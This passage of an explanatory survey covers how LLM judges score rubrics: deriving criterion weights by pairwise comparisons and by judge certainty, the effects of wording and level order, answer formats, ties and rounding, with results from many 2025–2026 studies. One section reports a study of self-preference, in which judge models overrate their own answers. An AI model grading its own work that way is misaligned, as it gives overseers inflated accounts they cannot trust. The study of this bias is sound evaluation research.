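| Accuracy | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Clarity | 1/2 | 1 | 2 |
| Style | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

Ideally, every entry would equal the ratio of two weights, aᵢⱼ = wᵢ/wⱼ. Multiplying the table A by the list of weights w would then give back the same list, K times as large, where K is the number of criteria. Real comparisons rarely fit perfectly, so the method uses the principal eigenvector, the list of positive weights that satisfies

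Aw = λw

for the largest possible λ. In this example, the weights are 49%, 31% and 20%, almost the same as in the 50/30/20 rubric.

The value of λ shows how well the comparisons fit together. It equals K if they are perfectly consistent and is larger otherwise. The consistency index is

CI = (λ − K) / (K − 1)

and dividing it by the average index of random tables gives the consistency ratio. Here λ is 3.05, so the index is 0.027. Random tables with three criteria average about 0.58, which makes the ratio about 0.05. If the model had instead ranked accuracy above clarity, clarity above style and style above accuracy, λ would be 3.5, the ratio would be 0.43, and all three weights would be equal. When the ratio exceeds a set limit, the model compares all the pairs again with its earlier judgments and reasons in view. The new table replaces the old one only if it is more consistent.

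Every preference counts the same, so the comparisons can't record that accuracy matters slightly more than clarity but far more than style. The number of comparisons grows quickly with the number of criteria. Ten criteria require 90 calls per round, although the same weights then work for every answer to the question.

To test the weights, Yang and colleagues used them to predict which of two answers people or reference labels preferred. All methods used the same criteria and the same pass/fail verdicts. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions:

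| Benchmark | Equal weights | Numbers from a single prompt | Importance labels | Pairwise comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 77.1 | 77.8 | 78.2 | 79.5 |
| ResearchQA | 58.3 | 58.9 | 60.4 | 61.2 |
| JudgeBench | 76.2 | 77.0 | 76.3 | 78.3 |
| RM-Bench Chat | 74.0 | 73.1 | 76.0 | 76.9 |
| RewardBench Chat-Hard | 80.5 | 80.2 | 81.6 | 81.8 |
| RewardBench 2 Precise-IF | 72.0 | 72.3 | 74.6 | 76.2 |

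Pairwise comparisons did best on all six benchmarks. Yang and colleagues report a largest gain of 5.79% over equal weights, but that figure is relative. In percentage points, the gains range from 1.3 to 4.2. The researchers chose α and the consistency limit separately for each benchmark, which may slightly inflate the results, though the method's accuracy was stable for any α of 2 or more. Labels such as "essential" and "optional" did better than numbers from a single prompt on five of the six benchmarks, so asking a model for labels may work better than asking it for numerical weights.

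On some benchmarks, the choice of judge mattered more than the weights. With equal weights, replacing GPT-4.1-mini with Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite raised accuracy by 7.2 points on RM-Bench Chat and 7.3 on Precise-IF, but only 1.1 on Chat-Hard.

The results of a second study from October 2026 seem less encouraging. In *From Structure to Validity*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) also kept the criteria and verdicts fixed and changed only the aggregation. They tried reducing the weights of overlapping criteria, adding up scores level by level through a tree of criteria, and combining the two. With two judges, that gave six comparisons with the baseline, ranging from a gain of 0.27 percentage points to a loss of 1.67.

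Qian and colleagues' baseline, however, weighted each criterion by a language model's rating of its importance from 1 to 5, rather than weighting all criteria equally. They therefore found that more elaborate schemes add little to reasonable weights, which is compatible with Yang and colleagues' finding that reasonable weights do better than equal ones. Both studies tested the method for overlapping criteria. It beat equal weights on all six of Yang and colleagues' benchmarks, but hardly helped, or did harm, when compared with Qian and colleagues' baseline.

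One would expect small gains, because different positive weights can change which answer wins only when each answer is ahead on some criterion. Labeled examples make larger gains possible, as with the refitted weights in *JudgeProfile*, but those weights depend on the examples.

### Weights that depend on the judge's certainty

Another kind of weight reflects how reliable a verdict is, regardless of the criterion's importance. In *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ask the judge about each criterion six times in different words. The judge is probably certain if all six verdicts agree, and it is close to guessing if they split three to three.

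The method turns this agreement into a weight by using about 2,000 verdicts for which the correct answer is known. For each of these, it calculates the mismatch s, which is the distance between the share of "yes" verdicts and the correct answer, 0 or 1. For a new criterion, it takes the majority verdict and calculates the mismatch there would be if that verdict were correct. The weight before normalization is

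(1 + the number of known cases with at least that much mismatch) / (1 + the number of known cases)

Five "yes" verdicts out of six give a mismatch of 1/6. If 30% of the known cases have a mismatch at least that large, the weight is about 0.3. Six out of six give a mismatch of 0 and a weight of 1. This is a form of conformal prediction, which gives statistical guarantees without assuming a particular distribution. If the new case resembles the known ones, the probability that the verdict is correct but gets a weight of α or less is at most α. The researchers report that these weights predict human preferences consistently better than equal weights.

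Weighting verdicts by certainty can conflict with the purpose of a rubric. Accuracy is often both the most important criterion and the hardest to judge, so these weights would reduce its influence. The weights also change from one text to the next. Suppose an essay clearly fails accuracy and clearly passes clarity and style. All three verdicts have a weight of 1, and the essay scores 2/3, or 67%. If a second essay passes and fails the same criteria, but its accuracy failure is harder to detect and that verdict gets a weight of 0.1, it scores 2/2.1, or 95%. Anyone who uses such weights for grades should at least have a person review uncertain verdicts on important criteria.

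A judge's errors on a criterion affect the total score less when that criterion has a low weight. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch found that judges agreed least on low-weight criteria. When this pattern holds, weighting criteria by importance also reduces noise in the total. Suppose the judge's errors on accuracy, clarity and style are independent, with standard deviations of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9 points. The error in a plain average has a standard deviation of 0.36 points. With weights of 50/30/20, it falls to 0.28. If the standard deviations for accuracy and style were swapped, the plain average would stay at 0.36, but the weighted figure would rise to 0.48.

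## How the wording and order of the rubric change the score

Computing the weighted sum in code ensures that the weights are applied, but the criterion scores still depend on the prompt's exact wording and layout. A teacher might replace "rate the coherence" with "how coherent is this?", list the score levels from 5 down to 1, or label them A to E. These changes don't alter the task, so the scores should stay the same. But adding detail, such as a description of each score level, may give the judge new information, so the scores may change for a good reason. The change is an improvement if it brings the scores closer to those of human graders.

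### Rewording an instruction

In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) gave 25 judges pairs of instructions that differed only in wording. One pair was "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?", both requiring YES or NO. The test has 880 items: 250 statements to check for accuracy, 250 news summaries to rate for coherence, 250 pairs of passages to compare for relevance to a query, and 130 pairs of chatbot answers to compare. Each task has five instructions, and each item appears with two of them.

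Software checked that the two instructions in a pair allow the same answers, that "yes" means the same thing in both, that both use the vocabulary of the task, and that they aren't near-copies. These checks can't prove that the two instructions mean the same thing, and nobody independently rated the 40 pairs, but the instructions are so short and similar that a large difference in meaning seems unlikely. In an earlier version of the test, one instruction was to judge whether a text had errors, so "yes" meant the opposite of what it meant elsewhere, and judges that answered both wordings correctly looked inconsistent. Bellibatlu and colleagues have since withdrawn that version of the test.

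Judges also vary when the prompt stays the same, so the researchers ran each instruction twice to measure that variation. The loss in the table is a judge's agreement with itself on identical prompts minus its agreement across two wordings. The table leaves out judges that agreed with themselves less than 90% of the time on a task.

| Task | Permitted answers | Average loss of agreement, in points | Range across judges |
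|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 1 to 5 | 18.1 | 6.2 to 33.2 |
| Factual accuracy | Yes or no | 5.7 | 1.2 to 14.0 |
| Preference | A or B | 4.5 | 0.0 to 13.1 |
| Relevance | A or B | 3.4 | −0.8 to 11.4 |

Bellibatlu and colleagues treat a loss below 2 points as unimportant. The losses for coherence and factual accuracy clearly exceed that limit, even after allowing for similarities between models from the same developer. The evidence for the other two tasks is weaker.

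Coherence ratings changed the most, partly because a five-level scale offers more ways to disagree. When the researchers merged the levels into two groups, 1 to 3 and 4 to 5, the loss fell to 7.4 points. Most of the original changes were by only one level.

Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most stable of the 16 judges with usable results on all four tasks, and Llama 4 Scout was the least stable. Qwen3-32B was no more consistent than Qwen3-14B, the only comparison of sizes possible within a model family. The study included no OpenAI models, and the researchers turned off reasoning where they could. The instructions were only a sentence or two long, without weights or full level descriptions, so the figures may not apply to a long weighted rubric.

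### How noise hides the effect of wording

A judge can appear insensitive to wording because it is unreliable in general. Suppose it gives rating k with probability pₖ under one wording and qₖ under the other. The chance that its two ratings agree is Σ pₖqₖ. With identical prompts, its average chance of agreement is ½(Σ pₖ² + Σ qₖ²). The difference is

Σ pₖqₖ − ½(Σ pₖ² + Σ qₖ²) = −½ Σ (pₖ − qₖ)²

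Because of the squaring, small changes in probability have little effect on the loss of agreement. Suppose a noisy judge gives every essay a 4 with probability 0.6 and a 3 with probability 0.4, and a new wording reverses those probabilities. Its average rating falls by 0.2 points, but its agreement falls by only 4 percentage points. If the new wording instead makes a judge with no noise lower one essay in five by a full point, the average rating also falls by 0.2 points, but agreement falls by 20 percentage points.

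One version of DeepSeek V4 Flash gave the same coherence rating 63.0% of the time when the prompt was identical and 62.8% of the time across two wordings. Rewording lowered agreement by only 0.2 percentage points, but the judge changed more than a third of its ratings even when the prompt stayed the same, so the table excludes such judges.

The software around the judge can have the same effect. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran Claude Haiku 4.5 directly and then through an agent program that sent items in batches of 50. Its repeat agreement on coherence fell from 99.8% to 68.4%, and its agreement across wordings fell from 79.2% to 56.0%. The measured loss shrank from 20.6 to 12.4 points, even though the ratings were much less consistent. Anyone testing a prompt should run the judge exactly as they will use it and check the repeat agreement before the loss.

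### Reordering and relabelling the score levels

Many rubrics describe each score on its own line, from "Score 1" to "Score 5". In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) listed these lines in ascending, descending or random order. In other runs, they replaced the numbers with letters or Roman numerals. Neither change altered what each level meant, whereas Kim and colleagues had reversed the meaning of the numbers.

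The table shows how well five judges' scores correlated with human scores on 2,780 answers from BiGGen Bench, a general test of language models:

| Judge | Ascending, 1 to 5 | Descending | Random order | Letters | Roman numerals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.569 | 0.585 | 0.596 | 0.564 | 0.575 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.531 | 0.536 | 0.514 | 0.538 | 0.516 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.542 | 0.557 | 0.553 | 0.535 | 0.514 |
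| Qwen3-8B | 0.509 | 0.524 | 0.487 | 0.485 | 0.480 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.506 | 0.537 | 0.505 | 0.511 | 0.510 |

No change moved a correlation by more than about 0.03. Descending order helped all five judges here, but results were mixed on Vicuna Bench, a smaller set of 320 answers with reference scores from GPT-4.1. There, descending order lowered Qwen3-8B's correlation from 0.664 to 0.550 and raised DeepSeek-V3's from 0.431 to 0.499.

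Li and colleagues recommend trying unconventional layouts, such as descending order or letters, and warn that random order tends to make all judges less accurate. But in their own results, random order raised 8 of GPT-4o's 12 correlations, so it is safer to conclude that no layout is best for every judge.

These correlations also don't register changes in severity, so a new layout could still change how many students pass.

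### A preference for the first or last level

Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, treat a list of score levels as a multiple-choice question and test whether judges favor certain positions in it. They showed each text to six open models with the five levels in ten orders, chosen so that every level appeared twice in every position. A judge that always gives a text a 4 would choose each position in 20% of its answers. A departure from 20% means that a level's position influenced the choice.

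On news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last level in the list 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B favored the first level, choosing it 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%. GPT-OSS-120B chose each close to 20% of the time. With the levels in the usual order from 1 to 5, a preference for the last position should raise scores and a preference for the first should lower them, so the same layout can lead one model to give higher scores and another to give lower ones.

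Changes to the prompt did little to remove the preference. Telling the judges to ignore the order reduced its average strength by only 1%, and asking them to check step by step reduced it by 8%. Writing the levels as prose instead of a list made it 21% stronger. Adding worked examples for the two ends of the scale helped most, weakening the preference by about a third.

### The order of the criteria

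When one prompt covers several criteria, their order also affects the scores. Xu and colleagues rotated the six criteria in a story-writing rubric and the four in a news-summary rubric, and had the judges return only scores. Position had a statistically significant effect on the scores in 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion. Moving a criterion typically changed its average score by 0.2 to 0.5 points on a 1-to-5 scale. The largest shift was 0.80 points, for Qwen3.5-9B on the summaries.

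When the score on a criterion with a weight of 0.5 shifts by 0.80 points, the weighted sum changes by 0.4 points, even if code does the arithmetic. Swapping the weights of accuracy and style changed the polished essay's score by 0.9 points. Stureborg and colleagues found that criterion order had a smaller effect, but they measured only correlations, which can miss shifts in score.

The prompts in this experiment contained no weights and didn't ask for an overall score, so it is unknown whether listing a criterion first also gives it more influence on an overall score under implicit aggregation. A grader could test this by keeping the weights at 50/30/20, changing only the order of the three lines, and comparing the fitted weights.

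Scoring each criterion in its own call removes the problem. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared separate calls with a single call for the whole rubric. The single call made the small model Qwen2.5-3B more likely to mark criteria as met, especially those in the early and middle parts of the list. The effect was much smaller for the larger GPT-OSS-20B.

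### Averaging over several orders

If each order shifts the score in a different direction, averaging over several orders should make the score more accurate. Li and colleagues suggested this but did not test it. Xu and colleagues averaged each judge's scores over ten orders of the score levels and compared the result with ten runs in one fixed order. The average over ten orders correlated significantly better with human scores in 8 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset, by up to 0.083. The other four differences were too small to be conclusive.

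Averaging scores over a few orders of the levels gives most of the benefit of averaging over ten. If each order adds an independent error to the score, averaging over m orders leaves 1/m of the error's variance, so three orders remove 67% of it, five remove 80% and ten remove 90%. Three orders should then give about 74% of the benefit of ten, and five about 89%. The measured gains in correlation were close to this prediction, at 70% and 87% of the gain from ten orders. Ten runs in the same order gave only 8% of that gain. Random orders worked about as well as the carefully balanced set, so a grader can shuffle the levels three times instead of constructing a balanced set.

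Part of the gain may come from finer scores. The judges always picked their most likely token, so repeated runs in one order almost always gave the same whole number, while an average over different orders can be a fraction such as 3.7. Whole-number scores often tie, and averaging breaks those ties. This may partly explain why averaging changed the top-ranked of four answers for 15% to 41% of prompts in the study. The top choice changed for 21% to 38% of prompts even with GPT-OSS-120B, which had almost no position preference.

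Averaging can't correct an error that every order shares. A judge that is too harsh in all of them stays too harsh.

### Short criteria or a full rubric

*LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) compared short prompts with full rubrics on nearly 40,000 student essays. For essays with several criteria, the short prompt listed only the criterion names and the scale, while the full rubric also defined each criterion and described the score levels. Llama-3.1-70B was the best of the five open models. Agreement is again weighted kappa.

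| Essay set | Scores per essay | Agreement, short → full | Average difference from human scores, short → full |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0 | 1 | 0.533 → 0.601 | −0.39 → −0.05 |
| DREsS | 3 | 0.414 → 0.394 | −0.19 → −0.34 |
| ELLIPSE | 6 | 0.321 → 0.235 | −0.66 → −0.83 |

The full rubric helped all five models when they gave one overall score. When they scored several criteria, the short prompt did better in seven of ten comparisons and the full rubric in two, with one tie. Kucia and colleagues suggest that long descriptions of many criteria compete with one another and make the scores less consistent.

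Severity may be a simpler explanation for much of this. In all 14 comparisons that weren't ties, the prompt with higher agreement also had an average score closer to the human average. On DREsS, the full rubric made every model harsher, and weighted kappa falls when a judge is consistently too harsh. Correcting for severity with a small set of human-scored essays might remove the short prompt's advantage. But severity doesn't explain everything. For grammar on ELLIPSE, the full rubric moved Llama-3.1-70B's average slightly closer to the human one, yet agreement fell from 0.203 to 0.163. The model's grammar scores were also more bunched together, so they separated strong essays from weak ones less well.

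These models are old as of late 2026, and newer ones may handle long rubrics better. Still, the results are a reason to test a short rubric before assuming that more detail helps.

### Twenty-seven prompts for the same essays

Corsi, Marcoci and colleagues, in *Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Essay Scoring is Model-Specific*, varied three parts of a prompt at once. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash scored 153 psychology essays from three UK universities. The researchers tried every combination of these options:

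- Rubric detail: no rubric, a summary of the grade boundaries, or the full rubric.
- Calibration: no information about grades, the usual distribution of grades, or the distribution with a warning that language models give too many middling scores.
- Scoring strategy: score directly, assess three aspects before giving an overall score, or choose a grade band and weigh the evidence for it before choosing a mark.

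That makes 27 prompts per model. For each, Corsi and colleagues calculated the root-mean-square error, a typical distance from the human mark that counts large misses more heavily. The table shows the best and worst results at each university, with the error from simply giving every essay the average mark:

| University | Best result | Worst result | Average mark for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.84 (Gemini, full rubric) | 10.94 (Claude, no rubric) | 6.95 |
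| B | 9.74 (GPT, full rubric) | 13.89 (Gemini, full rubric) | 11.44 |
| C | 6.40 (Gemini, no rubric) | 10.19 (Claude, no rubric) | 7.02 |

The worst prompts did worse than scoring the essays without reading them. But the gaps of 4 to 5 marks overstate the effect of prompting, because the best and worst results at each university came from different models. The researchers also picked these extremes after seeing the scores, and they have not yet tested the best prompts on the 611 essays they held back.

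Comparing prompts within each model gives better evidence. Rubric detail explained 57% of the variation in error across Gemini's prompts (95% confidence interval 29% to 78%), but it had no significant effect for GPT-5.4 or Claude. Scoring strategy explained 35% of the variation for GPT-5.4 and 32% for Claude, and calibration explained another 24% for Claude. These estimates are rough because there were only 27 prompts per model.

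The prompt can explain a large share of the variation in error while changing each mark very little. It explained only 2.0% of the variation in individual scores for Gemini, 1.2% for Claude and 0.4% for GPT-5.4, since most of the variation came from the essays. But a shift of two or three marks in the same direction can put many students on the wrong side of a grade boundary. The study therefore supports testing each prompt on the model and essays it will be used with, and gives little reason to copy a prompt that worked at another university.

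### Adding a model answer

Some prompts include a reference answer with the score it deserves. When Li and colleagues labeled the reference answer with a score from 1 to 4, DeepSeek-V3 and both Qwen judges tended to give scores near that number. This resembles the anchoring that Kapetanovic and colleagues found with irrelevant prior scores, although the reference answer contained real information.

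A reference answer with full marks worked best. Without a reference answer, DeepSeek-V3 gave a 5 to more than half of the answers in one dataset, and adding one with full marks reduced this tendency. The reference answer's score had a larger and more consistent effect than the order or labels of the rubric's levels, so it deserves more care.

### Strict and lenient rules

A rubric can also specify how much evidence a judge needs before it gives credit. Zhang and colleagues added a strict rule to some prompts, added a lenient rule to others, and left a neutral version unchanged. The strict rule counts a requirement as met only if the answer shows it directly, while the lenient rule accepts reasonable support from the answer as a whole.

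They measured how far each verdict moved across the three versions. With scores converted to a scale from 0 to 1, the robustness of one verdict is

1 − (highest score − lowest score)

By this measure, judges that gave the verdict before the explanation were the most stable in seven of eight settings. Ratings from 0 to 10 were also more stable than true/false verdicts in seven of eight settings. But the formula favors ratings, because a rating that moves from 7 to 5 has a robustness of 0.8, while a verdict that flips from true to false has a robustness of 0.

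High robustness isn't always desirable when comparing a strict rule with a lenient one, because the two differ in meaning. Suppose a criterion requires advice to see a doctor, and the answer says only that "a rash like this may need attention". The answer should fail under the strict rule and might pass under the lenient one. A judge that gives the same verdict under both may have ignored the rule. A more informative test checks that clear cases keep the same verdict, borderline cases can change, and no answer passes under the strict rule but fails under the lenient one.

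A stricter instruction doesn't necessarily make a judge more careful, either, as the results for Llama in Uyar's BioRubric test showed.

Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, find individual verdicts that need human review by checking how much they shift when the rubric's wording or the order of the answers changes. On two benchmarks, five judges compared pairs of answers under a standard rubric, a strict one and one that put evidence first, with the answers in both orders. The researchers combined the resulting shifts with two measures of uncertainty and disagreement among the judges to give each verdict a risk score. On LLMBar, a test of instruction following, the majority verdict was wrong 37.1% of the time overall and 23.8% of the time in the half of cases with the lowest risk scores. When the best competing measure was used to choose the lowest-risk half,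 the error rate was 26.5%.

The strict rubric can't be the only cause of this improvement, because the risk score also beat the competing measures on two benchmarks where Ba and colleagues had no altered prompts and used only the other two signals.

### Stable but wrong

Stability under rewording reveals little about a judge's accuracy. A judge that gave every summary a 4 for coherence would be perfectly stable, and on the summaries used by Bellibatlu and colleagues it would match the experts' rounded rating 34.8% of the time. The best of the 25 real judges matched it 45.2% of the time, and only six reached 40%. None of the real judges gave every summary the same score, but choosing the most stable prompt could mean choosing one that makes the scores depend less on the text.

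A judge that ignores the weights and always takes the plain average of the criterion scores gives an essay the same score however the rubric expresses the weights, so it passes any test that only rewords them. To detect such a judge, a grader has to change the weights themselves. Checking whether the criterion scores are right requires human-scored essays.

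## How the required form of the answer limits the score

Most grading prompts end with an instruction about the form of the answer, such as "reply with only the number". This instruction determines which scores the judge can return and whether the grader's software can read them. A judge may apply the weights correctly and arrive at 3.5, but must return 3 or 4 if the prompt allows only whole numbers.

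### Four answer forms

A program called a parser extracts the score from the judge's reply. In one common format, the judge puts its answer between double square brackets so that the parser can find it anywhere in the text. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (Biskupski and Kleber, 2026) uses this format for labels such as "not_harmful", and it works the same way for numbers. The judge can return any score on the scale and add an explanation before or after it. But if the judge omits the brackets, the parser finds nothing. If the judge brackets both an initial score and a final one, the parser needs a rule for choosing between them.

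The other three forms use JSON, a text format that pairs labels with values so that programs can read them. In the scoring prompt of Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, a method for updating rubrics during training, the judge has to copy each criterion word for word and pair it with the string "0" for a fail or "1" for a pass. For the essay rubric, the answer might be:

```
{
  "The factual claims are correct": "0",
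  "A newcomer can follow the argument": "1",
  "The prose is varied and free of cliché": "1"
}
```

Code can apply weights to these verdicts, but the judge can't give partial credit. If the judge shortens a criterion, a parser that looks for the exact wording won't find the verdict. The quotation marks around "0" make it text rather than a number. In Python, `bool("0")` is true, so a parser that tests the text without converting it to a number counts every criterion as met.

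A third form asks only how many criteria the text meets. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, required a fraction "X/Y", where Y is the number of criteria:

```
{"score": "2/3"}
```

If the judge must answer only with the number of criteria met over the total, such as "2/3", its answer doesn't show which criteria the text failed. The judge can also get the total wrong. If it returns "2/4" for a rubric with three criteria, a parser that only divides the two numbers records 0.5 without an error message.

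The most flexible form is a JSON object with a separate field for each thing the grader wants:

```
{
  "explanation": "The essay misdates two events.",
  "accuracy": 2,
  "clarity": 5,
  "style": 5,
  "overall": 3.5
}
```

A structured object with labeled fields allows reasons, decimals and a check of the weighted sum. But one missing quotation mark can make the whole object unreadable, and the grader then loses every score. The labels also need care when a rubric includes faults. In the prompt that Pombal and colleagues used for medical answers, the field "criteria_met" is true when an answer commits a fault that the rubric penalizes, and the prompt includes several examples to make this clear. A parser that treated every "true" as a success would reward those faults.

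### Why a fraction can't carry weights

A fraction gives every criterion the same weight. Suppose the three essay criteria are pass/fail and have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. An essay that scores 2/3 could have a weighted score of 0.8, 0.7 or 0.5, depending on which criterion it failed. In general, the weighted score of a text that meets m criteria is at least the sum of the m smallest weights and at most the sum of the m largest.

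The fraction can reverse a ranking, as in the earlier example of the capital of France. The answer that failed only on correctness would get "2/3" and the correct one "1/3", even if correctness carried more than half of the weight. No later calculation can correct this, because the fraction doesn't show which criteria each answer met.

Pombal and colleagues compared the fraction with other forms in a study of self-preference, a judge's tendency to overrate its own answers. They used IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with criteria that software can check, such as a ban on commas. Nine open-weight judges assessed the same answers in four ways: one criterion per call, all criteria in one call, a fraction, and a direct comparison of two answers. For answers that should have lost to another, the study divided how often a judge was too generous to its own by how often it was too generous to those of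 unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

Direct comparisons showed clearly more self-preference than the other formats. Fractions showed about as much as separate verdicts on each criterion. For those separate verdicts, judging one criterion per call led to slightly more self-preference than judging all the criteria together, perhaps because a judge is more likely to mark its own failures as passes when the question is narrow.

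The similar results for fractions and separate verdicts don't show that the two forms are interchangeable for a long rubric. The study's totals imply that IFEval has only about 1.5 criteria per prompt, and when there is one criterion, "0/1" and "1/1" mean the same as fail and pass. The criteria also had equal weights, so the fraction was enough to compute the final score.

### Tie probability and effective levels

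Pass/fail, 1 to 5 and 0 to 100 scales offer 2, 5 and 101 levels, but a judge may not use them all. In *The Format is the Filter* (October 2026), Gondara, Novikova and colleagues measured how many levels judges use. Three judges scored 15,406 responses to 4,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a collection of AI-written answers that GPT-4 had already scored. The prompt always named the same four qualities: helpfulness, correctness, completeness and clarity.

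In three of the five formats, the judges scored one response at a time, replying with ACCEPT or REJECT, a number from 1 to 5, or a number from 0 to 100. In the other two, they compared each response with a fixed one, or compared every pair of responses to the same prompt. The judges always picked their most likely token and could not reason before answering.

The main measure was the tie probability, the chance that two randomly chosen texts receive the same score. If a share pₖ of the texts gets score k, the tie probability is

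T = Σ pₖ²

If T is the chance that two randomly chosen essays get the same score, 1/T is the effective number of levels. Suppose a judge gives 40% of essays a 4, 30% a 3, 15% a 5, 10% a 2 and 5% a 1. Then T = 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.0225 + 0.01 + 0.0025 = 0.285, and 1/T is about 3.5. The judge uses all five levels, but its scores tie as often as if it used about 3.5 levels equally often.

The table gives results for the three single-response formats. The last two columns concern choosing the best response to each prompt, with ties broken at random. "Right choice" means the chosen response also had GPT-4's highest score or tied for it. Picking responses at random would make the right choice 35.7% of the time.

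| Judge and format | Tie probability | Effective levels | Prompts with a tie for first place | Right choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, accept/reject | 0.501 | 2.0 | 78% | 50.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 1 to 5 | 0.240 | 4.2 | 60% | 58.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 0 to 100 | 0.143 | 7.0 | 45% | 60.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, accept/reject | 0.511 | 2.0 | 77% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, 1 to 5 | 0.304 | 3.3 | 64% | 57.2% |
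| Qwen3.5-9B, 0 to 100 | 0.101 | 9.9 | 40% | 61.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B, accept/reject | 0.578 | 1.7 | 78% | 48.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B, 1 to 5 | 0.261 | 3.8 | 66% | 48.3% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B, 0 to 100 | 0.121 | 8.2 | 47% | 53.7% |

On the 0-to-100 scale, the judges used only 33 to 37 different numbers, and most of their scores were multiples of five: 74.7% for Nemotron, 95.9% for Qwen and 99.6% for DeepSeek. Just four scores (45, 65, 75 and 85) made up 70.2% of DeepSeek's. The scale was therefore equivalent to one with 7 to 10 equally used levels by the tie measure, or 9 to 12 by a related entropy measure that counts rarely used scores more heavily. That is two to three times as many effective levels as the 1-to-5 scale had, from about twenty times as many available numbers.

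The format explained 97% of the variation in tie probability across the fifteen combinations of format and judge, and the judge explained only 0.4%. This is partly because a format with two possible answers can't have a tie probability below 0.5. The three judges also used each scale to a similar extent, so a grader can't expect to avoid ties by switching judges.

Kendall's τ_b, a common statistic, makes the coarsest format, accept/reject, look best. Kendall's τ counts the pairs of texts that the judge ranks in the same order as a reference, minus the pairs it ranks in the opposite order. τₐ divides the result by the number of all pairs, while τ_b divides by a smaller number when the judge's scores tie. If the reference ranks three texts a, b and c in that order, and the judge accepts a and b but rejects c, two of the three pairs are in the right order, so τₐ is 0.67, but τ_b is 0.82. Someone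 who needs the best text would pick a only half the time, because a and b tie. DeepSeek's accept/reject verdicts had a higher τ_b than its 0-to-100 scores (0.548 against 0.515) but a much lower τₐ (0.222 against 0.384).

Having few ties doesn't guarantee a good ranking. Comparing every pair of responses lowered the tie probability to 0.04–0.07, but the judges made the right choice less often than with 0-to-100 scores. Much of the problem was that the judges favored one position, and the response listed first in the data always came first in its comparisons. When a prompt had four responses, Nemotron picked the first-listed one 67.5% of the time and DeepSeek picked the last-listed one 44.6% of the time. Without a position preference, each figure would be about 25%.

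### No detectable difference after training

Gondara and colleagues then checked whether the format affects a model trained on the selected responses. For each format, they kept DeepSeek's top-scoring response to every prompt, and then the best 10%, 25% or 50% of those. They fine-tuned the small model Qwen3-4B on each set, which made 66 trained models, including the baselines. The models answered 300 new prompts, and four evaluation judges compared their answers with strong reference answers.

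With the 50% sets, choosing responses by 1-to-5 scores raised the win rate by 5 to 11 percentage points over choosing them at random, depending on the evaluation judge. But no format beat another under more than one of the four judges.

The formats may still differ in quality, because the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 3 to 5 points. Accept/reject also did slightly worse than the 1-to-5 scale in all 12 combinations of evaluation judge and set size, as one would expect given its many random choices. The formats selected largely different responses, with an average overlap of 2% in the smallest sets and 15% in the largest. The results were probably similar because many different selections are good enough to improve on random data. Training averages over hundreds of examples, so a random choice between two decent responses does little harm. A student receives only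 one grade, so its rounding isn't averaged out.

### How rounding hides a weight

If a criterion has weight w and its score changes by c levels, the weighted sum changes by w × c. On a scale from 1 to 5, a score can change by at most four levels, so a criterion with a weight of 0.1 can change the sum by at most 0.4. When the overall score must be a whole number, rounding often hides this change.

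The chance of seeing it follows from where the sum lies between two whole numbers. With weights in tenths, the sum can end in any digit from .0 to .9. If all ten endings are equally common, a rise of 0.4 crosses a rounding point in four cases out of ten. A rise of 0.1, from an improvement of a single level, crosses one in only one case out of ten. In general,

chance that the returned score changes = change in the weighted sum / step between permitted scores

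up to a maximum of 1.

On a 0-to-100 scale, the five levels of a criterion correspond to 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100. One level is worth 25 points, and a weight of 0.1 turns it into 2.5 points. That is half a step for a judge that answers in multiples of five, so the change is visible half the time. The table gives the chance that a one-level change on a single criterion alters the overall score, assuming that the judge computes the sum exactly before rounding it:

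| Weight of the criterion | Whole numbers from 1 to 5 | 0 to 100 in fives | Every whole number from 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 50% | 100% |

Real judges do worse than the figures in the middle column because they don't use all the multiples of five equally. If DeepSeek used only its four most common scores, the gaps between them would be 10 or 20 points, and a change of 2.5 points would affect the score only a quarter or an eighth of the time.

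The same arithmetic applies when the weights change instead of the text. The polished essay's three weighted sums can all round to 4 in whole numbers, but on the 0-to-100 scale they are 62.5, 75 and 85, which remain distinct even when rounded to multiples of five. A whole-number score that stays the same after the weights change is therefore weak evidence that the judge ignored them.

Testing many essays mostly removes the effect of rounding. Rounding adds an error with a standard deviation of about s/√12, where s is the gap between permitted scores. This is 0.29 points for whole numbers from 1 to 5. For multiples of five on the 0-to-100 scale, it is 1.4 points, or only 0.06 when converted to the 1-to-5 scale. The errors average out when the essays' exact sums fall at different places between the permitted scores, but not when the essays are all alike, because every score then rounds in the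 same direction.

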